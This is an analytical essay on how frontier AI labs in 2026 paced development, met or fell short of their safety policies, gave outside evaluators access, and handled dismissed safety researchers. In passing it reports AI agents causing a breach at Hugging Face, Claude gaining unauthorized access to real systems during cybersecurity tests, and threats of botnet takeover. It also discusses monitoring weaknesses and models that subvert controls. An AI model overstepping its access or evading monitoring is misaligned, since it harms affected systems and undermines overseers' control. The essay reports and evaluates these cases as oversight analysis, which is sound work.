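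Even a real delay to one training run may not slow a lab by the same amount. If a lab postpones a run by six weeks and its researchers use the time to find a method that makes the run four weeks shorter, the model arrives only two weeks late. Amodei acknowledged something like this in a footnote, which Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and will recover "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

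Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he suspects his model slightly understates the effect. He and Amodei could both be right, because Amodei was describing when one AI model will be ready and Lifland when AI in general becomes dangerous. Lifland's measure is closer to what people outside the lab care about, but his estimate depends on a model of how quickly AI will speed up its own development, which nobody can yet test properly.

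METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed gives another comparison. Ortutay reports that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, a year at the new speed would bring

2 × (52 − 6) = 92

weeks of progress at the old one. Anthropic would still be moving much faster than before.

The transfer of staff may be better evidence of a changed priority than the delay, because a company can end a pause faster than it can rebuild a team. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. We don't know what share of those teams has moved, so it's hard to say how much the transfers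 slowed Anthropic's development.

Anthropic has also accepted longer delays than this one. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei defended the company's record in October by pointing out that it had held back its Mythos model for four months.

### Why Amodei came to favour slowing down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei's first essay on the subject, argues for slowing down. In 2023, he thought a pause made little sense because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. Models at the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them would have taught researchers little about more dangerous ones. Today's models can do both, and Amodei now believes that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

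Two developments changed Amodei's mind about the need for that time. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every frontier lab to act as though the incident had happened to it.

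He concluded that labs must invest in safety and also slow down enough for that investment to work. He proposed three steps: labs would let outside evaluators work inside them, labs in democratic countries would agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The slowdown itself would come from the second and third steps, which depended on others.

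This was consistent with what Anthropic had been saying for months. In June, it argued that if one lab paused alone, the lead would pass to someone else without the wider deliberation the world needed. The company wanted several well-resourced labs in different countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others (Quartz, 2026). It added that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". The same week, OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

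More than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed the July statement, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic endorsed it as a company. Jain signed two months before OpenAI shelved the model she judged inadequate. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, but did not commit their employers to doing so.

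By November, Anthropic had slowed down slightly on its own. In his second essay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes AI can be built safely. He wants American law to require companies to assess the risks of each frontier model, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block a release or an internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Labs would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones.

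Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version of that last rule as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

### Whether pace has become a goal

Safety frameworks rest on the assumption that a lab should keep advancing as long as each model has adequate safeguards. Most of the 2026 pauses are consistent with this assumption. Anthropic will release its new models when its classifiers are good enough, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it failed its tests. Both labs enforced a standard, which is welcome, but neither asked whether a model that met the standard might still come too soon.

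The pretraining delay is harder to classify. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would require "a higher standard of alignment and security" for the next generation than it had at the time. Like OpenAI's plans for safety documentation, this could mean accepting less risk or only keeping risk constant as models improve. Anthropic has not published the standard, so we can't tell which.

The 14-day wait goes beyond the old assumption. It applies to every model that advances the frontier, however well protected, which implies that speed itself is a source of danger. This is a change in Anthropic's safety goals, because the company now gives up some research time it would previously have used.

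The change is very small, however. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says the offer is so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models remain before the point of greatest danger, so six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Lifland is more favorable and calls the experiment "non-negligible". He estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The 60 to 90 days Amodei wants required by law would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

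Amodei's preferred form of pacing is closer to the old assumption. Johnson reports that Amodei considered both limiting the computing power that labs may spend on AI research and blocking models that lack matching safeguards. He was more enthusiastic about the second because it rewards labs for making their models safer. Under that rule, a lab could move as quickly as it could satisfy the regulator. Lifland prefers the limit on computing power. He doubts that anyone can yet assess risk well enough to avoid contested judgments about which models are safe, and a limit would slow a lab down whether or not its safety argument was convincing.

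OpenAI's reasoning has moved in a similar direction, but its own rules don't yet reflect the change. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that labs might have to slow development so that society had time to "harden" against new capabilities. That reason would apply even to a model with excellent safeguards, since hospitals and power companies need time to repair their systems before other developers catch up. But in August, when OpenAI published its post on pacing model development, it made better security at OpenAI the condition for resuming the paused cyber research. Pachocki spoke that day of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to prepare for similar models being developed elsewhere. OpenAI's later proposals for international slowdowns and limits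 on capability do question the assumption, but they don't yet bind OpenAI.

Anthropic raised the question most directly in its roadmap of 19 October. EconoTimes reports that the company said policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to address the pace of development. Anthropic aims to publish a framework on pace by 15 January 2027, about when the pretraining delay is due to end, and has promised to explain why if it decides not to. The framework would clearly change Anthropic's goal if it required the company to slow down even when each of its models passed every test, but not if it only recommended rules for governments.

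Amodei has at least shown some of the inquiry that double-loop learning requires. In September he stated his old view of pausing, said what had changed and explained why he now wanted to slow down. He has not reopened the larger question of whether Anthropic should be at the frontier. He wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he did not say there what evidence would persuade it.

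### Why the critics were not satisfied

A pause on general release protects the public from misuse but does much less about the risks of using a model inside the lab. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. A lab can also use an unreleased model to build its successor, the process that worries Amodei most. Anthropic did restrict internal use of one model and introduce the 14-day wait, but it continued research throughout and can use a new model in that research once the wait ends.

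A voluntary pause is also easy to reverse. Anthropic will decide in January whether its own progress is good enough, by a standard that outsiders can't see. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei is prepared to extend the delay and hopes to formalize the company's voluntary steps over time. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. A law would guard against reversal much better than a promise could, since Anthropic has already withdrawn one promise to pause.

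Some of the strongest criticism came before the pause was public. On 18 November, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, condemned Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement. In *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused the company of wearing "two faces", warning the public about uncontrollable AI while telling investors that self-improvement was a competitive advantage. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, said Anthropic should immediately stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and push for laws requiring its competitors to stop too.

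Both men had signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, along with the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several Nobel laureates. The signatories said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of using its reputation for safety to court investors and employees. Their complaint is about decoupling, although they don't use the word. The institute's best evidence is Anthropic's stock market filing, in which the company disclosed that Claude writes over 90% of its code and warned that it might soon meet its threshold for accelerated research. The filing shows that Anthropic was automating its research while its chief executive called for restraint. The warnings may still have been sincere, because someone can believe that a race is dangerous and still think it worse to drop out.

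Amodei's defence is roughly that a careful company at the front can lead the others to act more responsibly, in what he calls a race to the top. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, but says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead when staying ahead conflicted with being careful.

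Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. If even the most careful lab falls far short of what safety requires, drawing others into both races does more harm than good. Mowshowitz also notes that Amodei concedes in a footnote that a lab can still pull others up without being in the lead, though less powerfully. Anthropic could therefore slow down by more than six weeks and keep some of its influence.

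A reader of StanislavKrym's post put the case for staying in the race into numbers. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops powerful AI quickly, and 60% if another lab does. Stopping alone would then make disaster more likely. The argument is valid if those are the only two outcomes, but a lab that slows down may also persuade others to follow or give governments time to act. If a longer pause had even a fair chance of producing a joint slowdown that raised the odds to 95%, it could be the better bet. For instance, with a 60% chance of success, the overall odds would be

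0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81%,

slightly better than racing. Nobody knows the real numbers. Lifland's group would take the gamble, pausing AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei has chosen to slow down by an amount that he thinks Anthropic can afford without losing its place.

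## Whether practice matched published policy

Anthropic's six-week delay seems to have gone beyond what its policy required. A lab can also do less than its policy requires, or follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Larkfield, for example, promised not to release a risky model until an outside team had spent 200 hours trying to get past its safeguards. If Larkfield releases the model after 120 hours, it has broken its commitment. If it pays for 200 hours but the test system is down for half of them, it has met only the wording of the commitment. If it pays for 400 hours, it has done more than it promised.

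We can't tell from the gap alone what Larkfield's goals are. It may have stopped at 120 hours because its managers cared more about the launch date than they admitted, which would mean they were acting on a different goal from the stated one. If so, we would expect the gap to return whenever a deadline was close, and to find that someone could have waited and chose not to. Or Larkfield may have been unable to hire enough skilled testers, in which case there should be a record of unfilled posts, and the gap should close once the testers arrive. Or staff may have counted 80 hours of automated attacks, because the policy never said that the team had to be human. To check this, we would need to know how staff read the rule before the launch, and whether they stick to that reading when it is inconvenient.

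### Failures Anthropic reported itself

In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short. It had used weak techniques to draw out its models' abilities, and it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had also replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without amending the policy, and it had not designed its tests in one area to give the promised sixfold safety margin. Anthropic judged that all four failures posed minimal risk.

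These look like problems of capacity and ambiguity. Anthropic thought the old wording on autonomy tests could be read either way, and it had no technique for predicting the safety margin with confidence. In response, it began tracking the weak techniques, which should help it comply with the rule. But it also relaxed the rule to fit its practice by doubling the time allowed between tests to six months. Anthropic argued that longer intervals would prevent rushed, poorer tests. That is a fair point, but a three-day delay is a weak reason for adding three months.

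The lapses Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 sound more serious. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted. Anthropic had also trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading, much as Google did by accident. These may not all be missed commitments, because Anthropic's policy doesn't regulate every step of training, but they show that its practice sometimes fell below what its own staff considered safe.

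On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which included a fourth incident from January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff discovered this further failure in August because they were assembling material for METR, an outside organization.

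Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no other incident as serious. The earlier search seems to have missed the fourth incident because of limited capacity. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for that search because there was so much material and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. After discovering the fourth incident, it published the case and widened the search more than three-thousandfold, which a company trying to hide its failures would be unlikely to do. Still, the discovery came seven months after the incident.

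### METR's reviews of the August risk report

Anthropic's policy requires regular Risk Reports, and METR reviewed two sections of the August 2026 report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. Anthropic had previously rated this risk very low. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing.

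Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples withheld from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

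A Risk Report is supposed to warn people when the danger grows. Anthropic published one, and METR accepted its conclusion, but if Anthropic's methods might miss a higher risk, the company has so far met part of this commitment only in form. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but Claude is hardly an independent judge of whether Anthropic's models are safe.

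METR had found similar problems with the previous report's section on automated research. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the models, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions.

METR had much more direct access to evidence in the autumn. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for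 nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

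These figures bear on Anthropic's honesty because in August the company had told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the internal version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the internal figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, so it thought the public report understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

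The public sentence was true of Anthropic's central estimate, 1.97. But that is only 1.5% below 2, and the uncertainty was many times larger than that, so Anthropic couldn't know whether the true figure was above or below 2. Anthropic published its judgment, as its policy required, but left out this uncertainty, which mattered most because a doubling in the rate of progress is also the policy's threshold for automated research.

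Karnofsky had described the pressure to find that models fell short of the higher thresholds, and a similar pressure may have shaped Anthropic's wording. Staff may also have been protecting commercial information, or may have thought "not yet by a factor of 2" was a fair summary of an estimate they considered too high. Earlier drafts, and the reasons staff gave for cutting the caveat, would help establish which explanation is right. Anthropic did give METR the internal version, so it didn't hide the estimate from its reviewer.

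METR still agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The day after METR published, Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, saying she thought the acceleration threshold had already been crossed. She works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the unredacted version. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. We can't tell whether METR's findings hastened the announcement, because Anthropic had already warned investors that it was close.

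### What readers had to take on trust

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described this as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could disclose the redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, which readers would need to judge how long it could last.

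Anthropic's reason is plausible, because publishing a technique that makes dangerous research faster could make every lab more dangerous. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic from anyone who might disagree with METR. Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

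The value of that judgment depends on METR's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR's autumn reviews show that it is willing to contradict Anthropic in public, which partly answers the concern about its ties, but the objection about authority remains because METR can only publish its disagreement.

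Anthropic has since given METR more access. In September, Amodei promised that embedded evaluators would have employee-like access and would verify whether the company kept its safety commitments. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that from 15 October, six METR staff could use almost the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis these staff publish. The company therefore kept its promise of access within about a month. But METR's autumn reviews mainly assessed whether Anthropic had judged its risks correctly. Checking whether the company did everything its policy promised would be a different task, closer to an audit.

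### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI has also loosened its control over what outsiders can publish. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. A month later, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the Hugging Face breach.

On 12 September, Sam Altman matched Anthropic's promise to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these principles included giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. This is standard practice for security flaws, because attackers could otherwise use the report to exploit them.

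OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests missed, and will set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

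Transluce published its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts of earlier runs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for non-public information to be redacted. Transluce accepts no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and can say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions.

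The most important restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was internal-only, so a public report under these terms could leave out that kind of model. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on them, but outsiders would not know what the full findings were.

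The table compares the terms of these assessments.

| Assessment | What the assessors see | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model and its raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic, October 2026 | The internal Risk Report | Anthropic could veto or redact, but redacted nothing |
| METR on Anthropic's acceleration, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
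| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A few models, selected tests and transcripts | OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This rule partly protects OpenAI from one employee's mistaken remark, but it makes it harder to publish the evidence that best reveals which goals OpenAI acts on, such as an account of why managers overrode a warning.

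Several researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. So OpenAI has not yet fulfilled Altman's pledge, though its practice goes further than the text of version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessors but worries that OpenAI is backing away from the pledge.

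The shortfall may come from a lack of capacity, because it takes time to build secure workspaces and agree on rules for outsiders who can see a company's most valuable secrets. Anthropic gave broader access within about a month of its own promise, although it already had METR staff working inside the company. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment and deeper access in early 2027. That would make the capacity explanation much more plausible, whereas unchanged access would suggest that OpenAI never wanted to give as much as Altman offered.

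Shorter exercises have already tested whether the labs' monitoring works. According to METR's *Updates*, METR reported in March that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, had done the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Both labs invited the attacks, which suggests they wanted to know about any weaknesses. Neither had promised that its monitoring was flawless, so the vulnerabilities don't show that either lab missed a commitment.

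### When practice came before the text

Anthropic has sometimes done more than its policy required and then added the practice to the policy. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed the risk from misaligned models in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations that might apply later. They concluded that the risk was very low but "not fully negligible", and published reviews by colleagues and by METR. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised similar reports for all frontier models clearly more capable than that one. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy made risk reporting a general requirement.

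Anthropic had begun writing the reports before version 3.0 required them. The requirement therefore formalized an existing practice, and some of the learning behind it took place in 2025. This is relevant to critics' view that version 3.0 replaced a promise to pause with a promise to write reports.

Google, Meta and OpenAI also accepted scrutiny voluntarily when they joined Anthropic in a METR pilot in February and March 2026. The pilot assessed the risk that AI agents inside the labs could operate outside their developers' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) did not depend on important information that the companies had redacted, except where it noted otherwise. A voluntary exercise is a weaker commitment than a rule because a company can decline the next invitation without breaking a promise.

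The goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap aren't binding, but GovAI notes that Anthropic says missing them would "reflect poorly" on it. Before the goal it met in October, the company had reported meeting two others by April 2026: launching its security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards.

The goals met in April were easy to meet in form, because a company can launch a project that achieves nothing or write a report that nobody acts on. Anthropic partly addressed this by replacing the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. This was an improvement because outsiders learn more from whether a project reaches a stated result than from whether it has begun. Outsiders still can't read the data retention report, so they have to trust Anthropic's word that it was comprehensive.

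### Scores for promises kept

Comparisons across companies are limited by the same lack of evidence. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on eight promises made to the American government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

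The study scored what companies had publicly disclosed, so a company could score zero either because it protected its weights poorly or because it didn't disclose good protections. Keeping some security details private is sensible, but the companies had made their promises to the public, and most gave the public almost no way to check this one.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on both policies and practice. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest grade, a C+, in the December 2025 edition. The institute relies partly on what companies tell it. In a survey for the July 2025 edition, OpenAI reported that METR, Apollo Research and others had tested its o3 model, and that assessors had received both early versions and the final launch candidates (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Such an answer can show that outsiders tested the model, but not whether OpenAI would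 have delayed the launch if they had found a problem. The grades also predate everything the labs did in 2026, and the institute campaigns against the companies it grades, so they are best read alongside other evidence.

### Late documents and California's law

Most early complaints about broken promises concerned missing documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google considered the first release experimental, so the dispute was partly over what counted as a release. xAI had less excuse, since it promised in its draft framework of February 2025 to publish a revised version within three months and did not do so until August.

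These cases are in the past. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model, so a late report may now break the law. Google published a safety and security report for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. More recent disputes have been about what the labs did.

In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. Its framework calls for safeguards against misalignment when a model at that level is widely used inside the company, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that its framework was ambiguous on this point.

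This may be an honest disagreement about a badly drafted rule. But OpenAI wrote the rule and chose the reading that let the release go ahead. An internal memo from before the launch with the same interpretation would support OpenAI's account. If staff had assumed the safeguards were required until they threatened the launch date, that would be evidence that OpenAI was acting on a different goal from the one it had published. Only California's attorney general can bring a case under the Act, and the Midas Project's allegation doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the law.

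A clean legal record would be weak evidence that Anthropic follows its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic wrote a different document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays the criticism that this framework contains no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defends the omission as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic could therefore let a model work unmonitored on sensitive research and still comply with the framework, even if the scaling policy described better practice.

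Employees are often the first to notice a gap between a lab's practice and its published policy. In March 2026, Anthropic published an update to its policy on reporting noncompliance that gave staff more ways to report a suspected violation and let them ask informally whether something might be one.

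## Whether staff could question the goals

Employees can report what they think is a breach of a lab's policy, but it is harder for them to object that the policy itself accepts too much risk, because they have to tell their managers that a decision was wrong. Argyris thought that people avoid conversations like this or handle them badly, and that this is largely why organizations rarely examine their goals.

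### Why examining a goal takes open challenge

Anderson retells one of Argyris's examples in *Argyris and Schön's theory on congruence and learning*. A management consultant said that if he disagreed with a client, he would explain how he understood the disagreement, then negotiate what kind of data would resolve it. A tape recording of such a disagreement showed him pushing his own view and dismissing the client's. He probably wasn't lying, but he needed someone else to show him the mismatch. He couldn't have found it by reflecting on his values, because he already believed in listening to clients.

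The consultant was acting on Model I, the habits of control and face-saving that Argyris and Schön found in nearly everyone they studied. People who follow it decide alone what the task is and what others can bear to hear. They judge without giving examples, treat their own view as obviously correct and don't mention embarrassing facts. *Chris Argyris* gives "Lets not talk about the past, that's over" as a typical phrase.

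Suppose the research director at Larkfield, our invented lab, is sure that a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year is low enough. A biosecurity analyst has doubts but remembers the director telling the last person who raised the subject that it was settled. So the analyst says nothing, and the director takes the silence for agreement. Nobody asks why the subject never comes up, because that would embarrass the director too. This defensive routine preserves the director's belief by keeping people from testing it, and each year without an objection makes the director more confident.

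Under Model II, the director would still argue for the figure, but would also present the evidence for it, ask for objections and say what finding would change the decision. Anderson points out that Model II doesn't mean giving up control, since that would only hand one-sided control to the other party. A lab can therefore overrule its safety staff or enforce secrecy rules and still be open to double-loop learning, as long as it gives staff reasons they can check and lets them argue back.

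Most people say they believe in Model II, so a lab's statement that it welcomes disagreement is weak evidence that it does.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The researchers published their own account on 8 October. The next day, OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

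| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | Co-led the programme on safety cases | Access to an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, and IT failed to remove it when she asked |
| Balesni | Tested models for misalignment and worked with other labs on keeping models monitorable | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed |

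Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three of the company's oversight bodies. The letter says that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way. The three said they had followed the norms of the time, and denied leaking a story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They mainly feared that colleagues could no longer tell what was allowed, and would stop raising concerns or working closely with outside experts.

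OpenAI told NPR that all three fired employees had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also quotes an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

The two accounts could describe some of the same conduct, which Korbak considers part of his job and OpenAI may consider mishandling information. The disagreement is over whether a clear rule existed at the time and whether OpenAI applied it evenly. The written policy, any earlier warnings and the treatment of colleagues who had done similar things would help settle this, but OpenAI has not made them public. It may have good reasons, such as protecting privacy or the information. However, Korbak says the company told him no details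 and put nothing in writing. If so, privacy can't explain why it withheld the details from him, because he was the person accused.

Argyris would call "breach of trust", given without an example, a Model I judgment. Balesni's claim that the firings were "pretextual" has a similar weakness, because it attributes a motive that outsiders can't check. But he invited OpenAI to write to the three of them with its specific concerns, which is closer to Model II.

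The firings could discourage dissent even if OpenAI was right about all three, because the remaining staff don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong. The evidence that dissent was discouraged comes mostly from the researchers themselves, who had already left. They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, lists METR among the four groups in its pilot. The outside assessors still got less access than Altman had promised.

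Korbak and colleagues also challenged one of OpenAI's goals. They argued that labs that rely on monitoring to keep models safe should not go ahead with developments that make models harder to monitor. Following this rule might mean giving up a more capable design. The memo said OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations, but the company had released Astra a month earlier. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote in September that OpenAI had acknowledged Astra would be less monitorable, and asked why the company had deployed it anyway. To show that it shares the researchers' goal, OpenAI would have to turn down a useful design because it would be harder to monitor.

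### What happened to the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent one. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, just after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI denied this. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrected the site's own story, saying the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

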